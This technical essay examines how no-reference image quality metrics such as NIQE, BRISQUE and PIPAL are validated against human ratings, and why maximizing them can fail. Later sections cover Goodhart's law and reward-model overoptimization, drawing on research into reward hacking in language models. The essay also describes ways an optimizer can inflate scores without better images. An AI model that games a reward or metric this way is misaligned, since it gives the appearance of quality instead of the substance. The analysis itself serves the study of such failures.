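With a single feature, the score would be the difference between the two averages divided by a typical spread. Suppose the feature averages 2.0 in the good photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 1.4 in the new image, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The score is 0.6 / √((0.09 + 0.16) / 2), or about 1.7. A score of zero would mean the averages match exactly, but real photographs don't get that close. BasicSR, an open-source toolkit for image restoration, includes a version of NIQE that gives a test picture of a baboon a score of 5.73.

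An optimizer can lower NIQE by bringing an image's averages closer to those of the good photographs, as the designers intended. But the image's own covariance is also in the denominator, so making the patches less alike lowers the score too. If the standard deviation in the example rose from 0.4 to 1.0, the score would fall from 1.7 to 0.8 with no change in the average. Images with uneven statistics therefore score better, though viewers have no obvious reason to prefer them.

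Although NIQE is trained without human ratings, its scores agree closely with viewers' judgments on LIVE. *A Feature-Enriched Completely Blind Image Quality Evaluator* (Zhang, Zhang and Bovik, 2015) reports a rank correlation of 0.906 on the full database. University of Colorado Boulder's *Completely Blind Algorithms* lists a slightly higher figure, 0.9135, without naming the image set. This is stronger support for natural scene statistics than BRISQUE's result, because NIQE could not have learned what LIVE's viewers disliked. For the common distortions in LIVE, damage makes a photograph's statistics unusual, and greater damage generally makes them more unusual.

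### IL-NIQE and unfamiliar distortions

Zhang and colleagues also introduced IL-NIQE, which keeps NIQE's features and adds statistics of brightness gradients, color, and the responses of filters tuned to detail of a particular size and direction. It scores each patch separately and averages the results. To build its model of good photographs, four students each collected 100 pictures of people, plants, animals and man-made objects from the internet. The model uses the 90 pictures that at least five of seven other students judged to be very good.

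Like NIQE, IL-NIQE isn't trained on ratings, but Zhang and colleagues chose settings such as the patch size by checking which best matched viewers' ratings of 544 images from TID2008.

They then compared the metrics on image sets other than LIVE. The table gives rank correlations from Zhang and colleagues, with BRISQUE trained on LIVE.

| Image set | BRISQUE | NIQE | IL-NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TID2013 (many distortion types) | 0.367 | 0.311 | 0.494 |
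| CSIQ | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.815 |
| LIVE Multiply Distorted, blur and JPEG | 0.791 | 0.871 | 0.891 |
| LIVE Multiply Distorted, blur and noise | 0.299 | 0.795 | 0.882 |

BRISQUE reached a correlation of 0.896 on the four familiar distortion types in TID2008, but only 0.367 on the full set of types in that dataset's successor, TID2013. It also did poorly on images with both blur and noise, although it had been trained on each separately. When Zhang and colleagues trained BRISQUE on TID2013 and tested it on LIVE, the correlation was only 0.088. The 36 features were the same, so the failure came from the regression. NIQE, which has no regression, did much better than BRISQUE on the combined distortions but slightly worse on TID2013.

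None of the metrics in the study gave satisfactory results for changes in contrast, color saturation or average brightness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the features may not capture these changes well, but they also question whether viewers rate such changes reliably.

The normalization formula in BRISQUE and NIQE supports the explanation about features. Adding the same amount to every pixel raises the local average by that amount and leaves the normalized values unchanged. Doubling the contrast changes the value for the pixel in the earlier example from 10/(9 + 1) to 20/(18 + 1), or from 1 to about 1.05. Raising the contrast, which greatly inflated VMAF, should therefore have little effect on these scores in textured areas. That removes one way to exploit them, but it also makes them poor at detecting when a generator makes the contrast far too strong or too weak.

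### BLIINDS-II

BLIINDS-II, by Saad and colleagues, applies the same premise to a different description of the image. It divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 5 by 5 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, to express each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Four features describe each block:

- the shape of the curve that fits the strengths of the patterns
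- how much those strengths vary relative to their average
- how the energy divides between coarse and fine patterns
- how much the statistics differ between directions.

The program averages each feature over all blocks and again over the most extreme 10%, because viewers judge an image harshly for a few bad areas. Doing this at three image sizes gives 24 numbers, which a probability model trained on ratings turns into a score. The median rank correlation was 0.920 on LIVE. When the model was trained on LIVE and tested on the four TID2008 distortions that Mittal and colleagues used, the correlation was 0.854.

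Saad and colleagues also tested the metric on unfamiliar distortions by removing each of LIVE's five types in turn, training on the other four and testing on the one removed. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.90 for four of the types, but only 0.10 for white noise, which they attribute to white noise being very different from the other distortions. The four high correlations are limited evidence that the metric works on unfamiliar distortions, because those types resemble one another. JPEG2000 compression blurs the image, and LIVE's transmission errors affect images already compressed with JPEG2000. A generator's mistakes may be as unlike compression and blur as white noise is, and if the correlation for them were also 0.10, the score would be almost useless for detecting them.

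### A metric for super-resolution

One remedy is to collect ratings of the kind of image the metric will judge. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2016) did this for enlarged images in *Learning a No-Reference Quality Metric for Single-Image Super-Resolution*. They argued that metrics trained on noise and compression are less effective for super-resolution, which can introduce incorrect fine detail. They shrank 30 photographs by six factors and enlarged each result with nine programs, producing 1,620 images. Fifty people rated every image from 0 to 10. For each image, Ma and colleagues discarded the ten most extreme ratings and averaged the other 40.

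Their metric uses three groups of features. One group describes detail within small blocks, much as BLIINDS-II does, and another describes detail across the whole image at several scales and directions. The third comes from the singular values of small patches, which show how much of a patch a few simple patterns account for. The singular values fall quickly in a blurred patch, because a few patterns account for nearly all of it, and more slowly in a sharpened patch. A set of decision trees predicts a rating from each group, and a linear formula combines the three predictions.

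Unlike the blur tests described earlier, the ratings included oversharpened images. In one example, viewers preferred one program's output to another's that was too sharp. PSNR, SSIM and a third full-reference metric ranked the oversharpened image higher because the preferred image was misaligned with the original by half a pixel. The new metric ranked the two images as the viewers did.

However, Ma and colleagues collected the ratings in a way that makes overall agreement easier to achieve. Before rating, viewers saw examples from a simple enlargement program with suggested scores, such as 8 to 9 for twofold enlargement and below 2 for eightfold. The amount of enlargement also affected the ratings more than the choice of program did. A metric could therefore match viewers' ratings well over the whole set mainly by detecting how much each image had been enlarged. Developers usually need to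 compare programs at the same enlargement, where the differences are smaller. The PIRM contest later ranked super-resolution programs by a combination of Ma and colleagues' metric and NIQE.

### The denoising experiment

Mittal and colleagues used these statistics to improve images in the same paper that introduced BRISQUE. In the experiment described earlier, they used BRISQUE's features to choose a setting for the denoising program BM3D.

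The gain they reported shows that BRISQUE's 36 features contain useful information about how noisy an image is. This fits another result in the paper, where a program used the features to identify the type of distortion in LIVE images and had a median accuracy of 100% for white noise. The gain doesn't show that improving an image's BRISQUE score improves the image, because the experiment replaced the regression on human ratings with a new one and so never used that score.

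The experiment also had no held-out judge, meaning a metric or group of people that assesses the results but played no part in the optimization. MS-SSIM both guided the training and measured the result. If MS-SSIM gives higher scores to images with too much or too little smoothing, the regression would learn to produce such images and still score well on the test. MS-SSIM agrees well with viewers' ratings on LIVE, but LIVE contains no denoised images, so that agreement can't rule out this bias.

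### What the statistics leave out

BRISQUE reduces the 393,216 brightness values of a 512 by 768 pixel image to 36 numerical features, so very many different images must have the same features and therefore the same score. Because each pixel's brightness can change independently, there are also 393,216 independent ways to alter a single image slightly. Keeping the features fixed imposes at most 36 constraints, so at least 393,180 independent ways remain to alter the image with almost no effect on the features.

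Any metric that produces a single score has to give many images the same score. This isn't a flaw in itself, since two good photographs of different scenes should score alike. It is a problem when images of very different quality share a score, and some of these cases are easy to find from the formulas.

BRISQUE and NIQE give a photograph and its negative the same score. Inverting an image's brightness changes the sign of every normalized value but not its size, so the curve fitted to the values keeps its shape and width. The product of two neighbors also stays the same because both switch sign. Turning a photograph upside down leaves BRISQUE's features essentially unchanged too, since every pixel keeps the same neighbors along the same four directions.

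An optimizer could also exploit flat areas, because dividing by the local deviation amplifies faint detail. Grain with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels, out of a range of 255, has a deviation of about 0.67 after normalization, while a texture ten times as strong has a deviation of about 0.95. Faint grain could therefore change the statistics of a clear sky almost as much as heavy texture, although the two would look very different.

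BRISQUE and NIQE also discard color, which helps explain why NIQE scores agreed only weakly with viewers' judgments of the colorized photographs that Zhuang and colleagues studied. BasicSR's version of NIQE uses only complete patches of 96 by 96 pixels, so in an image 512 pixels high and 768 wide it drops the bottom 32 rows, about 6% of the image. IL-NIQE includes color, but it resizes every image to 504 by 504 pixels before scoring it, so a flaw a few pixels across can largely disappear from a photograph several thousand pixels wide.

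These metrics measure texture, edges and, in IL-NIQE's case, color, but not what an image depicts. A generated hand with six fingers can have the same skin texture as a real hand, and a shop sign in meaningless letters can have edges as clean as those of a readable one. The distortions in LIVE did not change what the photographs depicted, so the metrics could agree well with viewers there without being able to detect such errors.

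## What agreement with human ratings shows

The correlations reported for BRISQUE, NIQE and most other quality metrics come from a procedure that engineers developed for television. Viewers rate a set of images, and researchers remove unreliable ratings, average the rest, and correlate the averages with the metric's scores. The result depends on the images as much as on the metric. NIQE, for example, has a rank correlation with viewers' ratings of 0.91 on one set of images and 0.02 on part of another.

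### The viewing test

ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) explains how to run viewing tests. A laboratory should normally use at least 15 viewers, none of whom helped develop the system under test, and call any smaller study informal. The laboratory checks the viewers' eyesight and color vision, shows them examples of the damage they will see, presents the images in random order, and limits each session to half an hour. The first five or so ratings don't count, because viewers are still getting used to the scale.

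The laboratory must report each average with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.96 × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and N is the number of viewers. If s is 0.8 on a five-point scale, the interval is ±0.40 with 15 viewers and ±0.12 with 175.

One of ITU's methods for removing unreliable viewers counts how many of a person's ratings lie more than two standard deviations from the average for the same image, or about 4.5 if the ratings don't follow a bell curve. The laboratory removes a viewer if more than 5% of their ratings are outliers and the high and low outliers are roughly balanced. For example, it removes a viewer who has 8 high outliers and 6 low ones among 200 ratings. A viewer with 14 high outliers and no low ones stays in, since a lenient viewer can still put images in a sensible order.

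For online studies, where conditions vary more, the ITU describes a gentler method. It estimates how lenient and how inconsistent each viewer is, subtracts the leniency from their ratings, and gives inconsistent viewers less weight. A viewer twice as inconsistent as another gets a quarter of the weight.

### Comparing scores with ratings

Before calculating the linear correlation, researchers usually fit the S-shaped curve mentioned earlier. The Video Quality Experts Group, or VQEG, which brought together specialists from several ITU study groups, included a step for nonlinear scores in its 1998 test plan. One common curve, the logistic function, is

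p = 1 / (1 + exp(G × (D − M)))

D is the metric's score, M is the score at the middle of the curve, and G sets its steepness. The predicted quality, p, runs from 0 to 1. For a metric where lower scores are better, with M = 40 and G = 0.1, the curve converts to a five-point scale as follows.

| Metric score | Predicted rating |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 4.9 |

Lowering the score from 40 to 20 adds 1.5 points to the predicted rating, but lowering it from 20 to 0 adds only 0.4. A developer who optimizes the raw score rewards both changes equally. The curve that converts scores to predicted ratings keeps the images in the same order, so it doesn't affect the rank correlation.

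If a metric includes a regression, researchers also need separate images for training and testing, as in the repeated random splits used for BRISQUE. If versions of one scene appeared in both sets, the regression could learn which scenes viewers rated highly and score better on the test by recognizing them.

A test on a second database is stricter because the photographs and viewers are new, and the types of damage may be too. On a second database, BRISQUE did well on the types of damage it had been trained on and badly on others.

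ITU's *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation, qualification and comparison* (2020) covers how to compare a metric's predictions with human ratings. Its main statistics are the typical prediction error, the share of outliers, and the linear correlation. It also includes tests of whether the difference between two metrics is statistically significant, and guidance on considering a metric's worst results as well as its overall performance. Papers on image metrics often report only correlations, which makes large individual errors easy to miss.

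### Photographs with real defects

The main databases differ in where the flaws come from.

| Database | Images | Originals | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 779 | 29 | 5 simulated distortions |
| TID2013 | 3,000 | 25 | 24 simulated distortions |
| LIVE in the Wild | 1,162 | None | Phones and other mobile cameras |
| KonIQ-10k | 10,073 | None | Ordinary photography |
| SPAQ | 11,125 | None | Smartphone photography |
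| PIPAL | 29,000 | 250 | Simulated distortions and restoration programs |

In *KonIQ-10k*, Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019) explain why simulated flaws are a poor substitute for real ones. Photographs on the internet often have several flaws at once, in combinations that the older databases lack. Some flaws, such as missed focus or the blur of a moving subject, are hard to add to a good photograph.

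Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2015) recruited more than 8,100 people online to rate the images in LIVE in the Wild, and collected about 175 ratings per image (*Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality*). They could not control the participants' screens or lighting. To check the online ratings, they compared the averages for five images with averages from a conventional study and found a correlation of 0.985 (*Perceptual Quality Prediction on Authentically Distorted Images Using a Bag of Features*). Five images are too few to settle whether online ratings are reliable, and *BIQ2021* (2022), which introduces another database, argues that online rating saves time but is less reliable.

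Ghadiyaram and Bovik then compared several hand-built metrics on the old and new databases. The table gives rank correlations.

| Metric | LIVE (simulated) | LIVE in the Wild (real) |
|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| BLIINDS-II | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| NIQE | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| FRIQUEE | 0.93 | 0.68 |

They retrained BRISQUE on the ratings of the new photographs, so its drop in agreement with human ratings isn't due to a regression fitted to older data. Their own metric, FRIQUEE, uses 564 features instead of 36 and recovers part of the loss, which suggests that BRISQUE's features miss some of what viewers noticed. The task is also harder than on LIVE, because every new photograph shows a different scene, while LIVE contains many versions of the same 29 photographs.

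More training data also helps. *KonIQ-10k* (2018) retrains five no-reference metrics on each database and reports clearly better results on KonIQ-10k than on LIVE in the Wild. It attributes the difference to KonIQ-10k's larger number of images.

### Disney's test on real and generated faces

A study from Disney's research laboratory and ETH Zurich suggests that BRISQUE agrees with human ratings much more closely on real images (rank correlation 0.56) than on generated ones (0.13). These correlations measure something narrower than image quality.

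In *Self-Supervised Effective Resolution Estimation with Adversarial Augmentations* (2022), Kansy, Balletshofer and colleagues wanted to estimate an image's effective resolution, the smallest size it can be shrunk to and then enlarged from without losing anything. No database had labels for this, so they tested sharpness instead. They used 80 real photographs of four people and 80 images of the same people generated by a face-swapping network at different stages of its training. Fifteen viewers compared pairs of images of the same person and chose the sharper face, ignoring the background.

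The metrics scored the images with and without the background masked out. The table gives the rank correlations, including those for the learned metric MUSIQ, trained on SPAQ.

| Metric | Real, full image | Real, face only | Generated, full image | Generated, face only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| NIQE | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| CPBD | 0.23 | 0.54 | −0.29 | 0.69 |
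| MUSIQ (SPAQ) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

With the background masked, BRISQUE and NIQE agreed with viewers' ratings more closely on generated faces than on real ones. Kansy and colleagues attribute the poor results on full generated images to strong, unnatural flaws in the backgrounds, which the metrics measured but viewers had been told to ignore. The 0.13 is therefore not evidence that BRISQUE can't judge generated faces. It still matters to anyone who scores whole pictures but cares mainly about the face, because the background can determine which picture scores best.

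The high figures for generated faces also warrant caution, because the images came from a single network at different stages of training. Some were probably much blurrier than others, which would make the set easy to rank.

Kansy and colleagues also found that a metric can pass a simple simulated test and still fail on ordinary images. They trained one version of their network without a step that makes it less sensitive to tiny pixel changes. When they shrank a photograph by increasing amounts and enlarged it again, this version's estimates followed the true values closely, but its rank correlation with viewers' judgments of the 160 faces was only 0.21. When they repeated the simulated test with pixel values rounded to whole numbers, as in ordinary image files, the estimates rose beyond a certain point as the image lost more detail. They concluded that such a test can show that a metric is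 bad but not that it is good.

### Restored images in PIPAL

Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020) built PIPAL, the first rating database to include the output of GANs. They cropped 250 patches of 288 by 288 pixels from high-quality photographs, favoring textures that are hard to restore, and made 116 damaged or restored versions of each. The restored versions came from super-resolution and denoising programs, including 19 based on GANs.

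More than 500 people made 1.13 million choices between two versions of a patch, picking the one that differed less from the original. Gu and colleagues converted the choices into scores with the Elo system, which ranks chess players. If two images have scores A and B, the expected chance that a viewer picks the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning. After each choice, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move when the result is less expected.

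The table shows rank correlations with these scores. The perceptual index (PI) combines NIQE with the super-resolution metric of Ma and colleagues. PieAPP is a learned full-reference metric.

| Metric | Simulated distortions | Older super-resolution programs | GAN super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIQE | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| PI | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
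| PSNR | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| PieAPP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

For GAN images, the three no-reference metrics were almost unrelated to viewers' choices. Gu and colleagues suggest that simple image statistics can detect blur or noise because both make a picture look unlike a photograph, but a GAN's invented detail can have much the same statistics as real detail.

Another possible explanation is that viewers judged resemblance to the original, which no-reference metrics don't use. If a GAN gives a wall convincing bricks of the wrong shape, viewers may rate it lower even though it looks natural. Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020) call the direct comparison with no-reference metrics unfair for this reason in *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration*, a longer version of the paper. The near-zero correlations show that these metrics can't measure how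 faithful a GAN's output is to the original, but they don't show how well the metrics measure its visual quality.

The small patch size also put NIQE at a disadvantage. NIQE estimates how 36 features vary together from blocks of 96 by 96 pixels, and a patch of 288 by 288 pixels contains only nine such blocks. Its estimates are likely to be unstable with so few, which may be why it did so badly even on simulated distortions.

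### When all the images are good

A correlation also depends on how much the images differ in quality. Suppose that a metric's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error:

score = quality + error

If q is the standard deviation of the quality and e is that of the error, then

correlation between score and quality = q / √(q² + e²)

With q = 1 and e = 0.363, the correlation is 0.94, the same as BRISQUE's on LIVE. If a developer uses the metric to compare only good images, whose quality varies a fifth as much, q falls to 0.2 while e stays the same. The correlation is then 0.2 / √(0.04 + 0.132), or about 0.48.

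The metric is as accurate as before, but its errors are now larger than most of the quality differences it has to detect. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the chance that the metric ranks two randomly chosen images correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π, with the angle in radians. That chance falls from 89% to 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

For standard viewing tests, ITU tells laboratories to show the full range of quality, or at least some examples from the extremes, because viewers' grades depend on what else they see. This is sensible for collecting ratings, but it also makes high correlations easier to reach. ITU notes that including very good and very bad examples raises the correlation between one viewer's ratings and the average. VQEG avoided some of this problem in its first evaluation of video metrics by testing high-quality and low-quality video separately.

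In PIPAL, Gu and colleagues list average scores for 12 super-resolution programs published between 2013 and 2019. Across all 12, the rank correlation with viewers' scores is 0.83 for PI and 0.70 for NIQE. Both metrics put the four GAN-based programs ahead of the eight others, as viewers did. Among those four, however, the correlation is −0.4 for PI and −0.8 for NIQE. Viewers gave the highest score to ESRGAN, which both metrics ranked last of the four.

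Four programs are too few for a firm conclusion, since a random order would give −0.8 or worse one time in six. The four GANs also differed little in quality. They spanned only 53 Elo points, compared with 180 for all 12 programs, so viewers would prefer the best GAN to the worst about 58% of the time. But developers competing near the top need a metric that can detect differences this small.

The narrower range doesn't seem to explain all of the drop on individual GAN images. PieAPP's correlation fell from 0.74 on older programs to 0.55 on GANs. If range were the only cause, the formula above implies that quality varied about 60% as much among the GAN images. The correlation for the metric of Ma and colleagues should then have fallen from 0.62 to about 0.43, but it fell to 0.05. That gap is large, though the calculation is rough because it treats rank correlations as linear ones.

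Averaging a metric's scores over many images can help a developer compare systems if the errors are unrelated from image to image. In the example with a correlation of 0.48, averaging each system's scores over 100 images would cut the error to a tenth and raise the correlation to 0.98. But if the metric overrates a texture that one system puts in every image, averaging does not reduce that error, even in contests that use a large test set.

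Pooling databases can make a metric look better. FRIQUEE's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.68 on LIVE in the Wild, 0.78 when Ghadiyaram and Bovik added the original LIVE images, and 0.83 when they also added a set of images with two distortions each. They took the increase as evidence that the metric isn't tied to one database, but the added images have simulated distortions, which FRIQUEE scores accurately, so the overall figure could rise even if the metric got no better at scoring real photographs.

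A developer can't judge from a metric's correlation with human ratings alone whether a small gain in score is meaningful. ITU (2004) noted that even a full-reference video metric that has become an official standard needs an estimate of its resolving power, the smallest difference in score that reliably reflects a difference viewers see.

### Newer generators

PIPAL dates from 2020 and contains no output from diffusion models. Gu and colleagues chose the Elo system partly so that others could add programs without repeating the old ratings, but people must still judge the output of each new kind of generator.

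Recent results give little reason to assume that the older correlations carry over. For example, NIQE scores agreed only weakly with viewers' ratings of colorized photographs in a 2026 study by Zhuang and colleagues. Another problem for super-resolution is that researchers usually test it on photographs they have shrunk themselves, whereas users start with small, flawed pictures from real cameras. In *Self-Supervised Image Super-Resolution Quality Assessment*, Majlessi, Soltani and colleagues (2026) report that enlarging real pictures produces irregular flaws that vary widely and are hard to predict, and call judging the results "a challenging and underexplored problem."

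Even a new database of generated images would leave out the images that appear once developers start optimizing for the metric. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) points out that existing benchmarks compare metrics by their speed and their correlation with viewers' ratings, but not by how easily someone can raise the score without improving the picture. It cites a 2021 contest between video compression programs in which the programs with the highest VMAF scores were not the ones viewers rated highest.

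## Why predicting ratings does not justify maximizing the score

Developers who maximize a metric because it predicts human ratings rely on an argument with four steps, though they seldom write it out:

1. The metric agrees with viewers on a test set.
2. The images that the generator can produce resemble the test set.
3. The metric's errors stay small where its scores are highest.
4. So a higher score means a better image.

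Even a good metric ranks some pairs of images wrongly, so the conclusion that raising the score improves the images can hold only on average. With that qualification, it follows from the premises, but validation studies usually provide evidence for only one of them, that the metric agrees with human ratings on a test set. The argument also requires that the optimized images resemble those in the test set and that the metric is accurate among the highest-scoring images.

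### Agreement on a test set

The best argument for relying on a metric's agreement with human ratings is that selecting images by score works well when the metric's errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality. Suppose that quality also follows a bell curve and that the metric's correlation with quality is 0.94, like BRISQUE's on LIVE. A developer generates 1,000 images and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 values from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect metric would select an image of that quality on average. This metric would select an image with an average quality of 0.94 × 3.24, or about 3.05 standard deviations above the mean.

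Weaker metrics help too. The table gives the expected quality of the selected image, in standard deviations above the generator's average.

| Correlation with quality | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 3.24 | 5.30 |
| 0.94 | 1.45 | 3.05 | 4.98 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.94 | 3.18 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

In this model, a larger search always gives a better image on average if the correlation is above zero, but the score overstates the gain. If the score is quality plus error, the best of 1,000 images scores about 3.45 but has a quality of only 3.05. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that with bell-curve errors, expected quality is a fixed share (here 88%) of the score's distance above average.

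Evidence from language models is mixed. Developers train these models with reward models, which are networks that score answers. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task. A reward model's overall accuracy at ranking answers predicted very well where limiting the search would help, almost as well as a measurement of its highest-scoring answers alone. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that ranking accuracy often correlates poorly with a language model's performance after training.

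The worst output can also have the highest score even when the metric correlates strongly with ratings. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a generator can produce three outputs.

| Output | How often it appears | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between score and quality is about 0.88, because C is too rare to lower it much. A program that maximizes the score would produce only C.

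### Resemblance to the test set

Resemblance is easiest to defend when a developer only chooses among finished images, because the generator could have produced any of them anyway. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this defense into a guarantee:

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between score and quality among the generator's ordinary outputs. χ² measures how far optimization has shifted the generator's outputs. When a developer keeps the best of N images, χ² is (N − 1)² / (2N − 1). The table applies the formula to a metric with r = 0.94 whose scores follow a bell curve.

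| Images to choose from | Expected gain if errors follow a bell curve | Guaranteed gain whatever the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 2.36 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.05 | None |

The guarantee holds for searches of up to about 110 images, or up to 7 if the correlation is 0.60. Larger searches may still improve the image, but the result depends on what the metric's errors are like.

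The formula also requires a correlation measured on the generator's own images. A correlation measured on LIVE can't replace it, because a metric's agreement with viewers can differ greatly between image sets, as NIQE's does.

Training weakens the defense further, because it changes what the generator produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can have a low average error on its data and still produce a system that performs badly. This can happen when a kind of bad output is so rare in the data that overrating it barely changes the average error. Lukas Fluri cautions that this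 is a worst-case analysis, and that neural networks often do better than the worst case.

Developers can limit the shift by penalizing it, though the score being maximized then rises less. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot against a small reward model and used a larger model's score as a stand-in for true quality. The larger model's score started at 16.4 and fell to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.9 with a penalty based on χ².

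### Errors among the highest scores

Even if the generator's images resemble the test set, selection depends almost entirely on the highest scores. The best-scoring of 1,000 images has a 63% chance of coming from the top 0.1% of the generator's score distribution. A test set the size of LIVE, which has 779 images, contains on average fewer than one image that scores this high.

Suppose the metric overrates one image in a million by 10 points, where a point is one standard deviation of quality, and everything else is as in the earlier model. A test set of 779 images has less than a 0.1% chance of containing such an image, and the error lowers the metric's overall correlation by only about 0.00004. A search through ten million images almost surely finds one, and it will select one because the best ordinary image scores only about 5.6.

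| Images searched | Chance of finding an overrated image | Expected quality without the rare error | Expected quality with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.05 | 3.04 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 4.12 | 3.73 |
| 1 million | 63% | 4.57 | 1.85 |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% | 4.98 | 1.41 |

Quality peaks at about 3.8 when the developer searches around 50,000 images. Searching ten million gives a slightly worse result than searching ten, because the ten million include about ten overrated images that outscore all the others, so the search effectively chooses among those ten. The result is even worse if the feature that raises their scores also looks bad. A test set would need about three million rated images to have a 95% chance of including even one overrated image.

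Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the number of images searched approaches 1/δ. They also show how the outcome of a very large search depends on the distribution of errors, assuming that quality has an upper limit.

| Metric's errors | Quality of the selected output as the search grows |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, equally wide at every quality level | Rises toward the best possible |
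| Somewhat more extreme errors (Laplace distribution) | Levels off above average |
| Heavy-tailed, with far more extreme errors | Returns to average |
| Bell curve, widest for bad outputs | Can fall below average |

A rising quality curve doesn't rule out a later fall. In one simulation with heavy-tailed errors, quality was still rising at the largest search tested, 512 outputs, although in theory it must eventually fall.

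Bad images may well have the widest errors, since some artifacts receive terrible scores and others excellent ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze this case for answers that are either correct or incorrect. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, with averages m and standard deviations s, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

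N = exp((m_correct − m_incorrect)² / (2 × (s_incorrect − s_correct)²))

Suppose good images score 1 point higher than bad ones on average, with standard deviations of 1.0 for good images and 1.3 for bad. The formula then gives about 260 images. A developer who compared only two images at a time would see the metric favor good ones and have no warning.

The best reason to trust a metric's highest scores is that extreme errors may be uncommon in practice. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a system can earn an arbitrarily high reward without becoming more useful, even if it is penalized for drifting from the original model. But when they examined the scores of two reward models for language, most of the evidence pointed to light tails. They also prove that optimization works when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to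 quality, but they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice.

BRISQUE's score has a highest and a lowest possible value because each rated training image can add or subtract at most a fixed amount. This rules out unlimited errors, but not errors as large as the 10-point one in the example.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Chasing the Tail* that a metric used as a reward can guide training to a nearly optimal result even if it ranks only the best 10% of outputs correctly. A reward that reverses the order of the best outputs looks acceptable under light optimization but fails under heavy optimization. Their calculation assumes that outputs of equal quality always receive equal scores, so it doesn't cover errors such as giving an image 10 points it doesn't deserve.

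### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect metric, because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. For example, the best-scoring of 1,000 images has a score of 3.45 but a quality of 3.05.

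In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores lie outside the range in which people observed the relationship between score and quality. The Laplacian score, for example, tracks quality among blurred photographs but not among oversharpened ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the relationship can change abruptly.

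Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the score without changing the property that made it informative. For example, adding grain to a blurry picture raises its Laplacian score without bringing it into focus.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the metric's designer. For example, Netflix wanted VMAF to measure quality, but the developers who wrote libaom's tuning mode wanted a higher score.

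In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. For image metrics, further optimization only wastes computing time under the weak form, but under the strong form, stopping earlier would have given a better picture.

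### Over-optimization curves from language models

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimization pressure increases. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and tracked its score from the large one, which they called the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, even as the score being optimized kept rising.

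Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the system has drifted from its starting point:

best of n answers: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets the early gain and β how quickly it fades, with different values for each method. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it on searches of up to 60,000.

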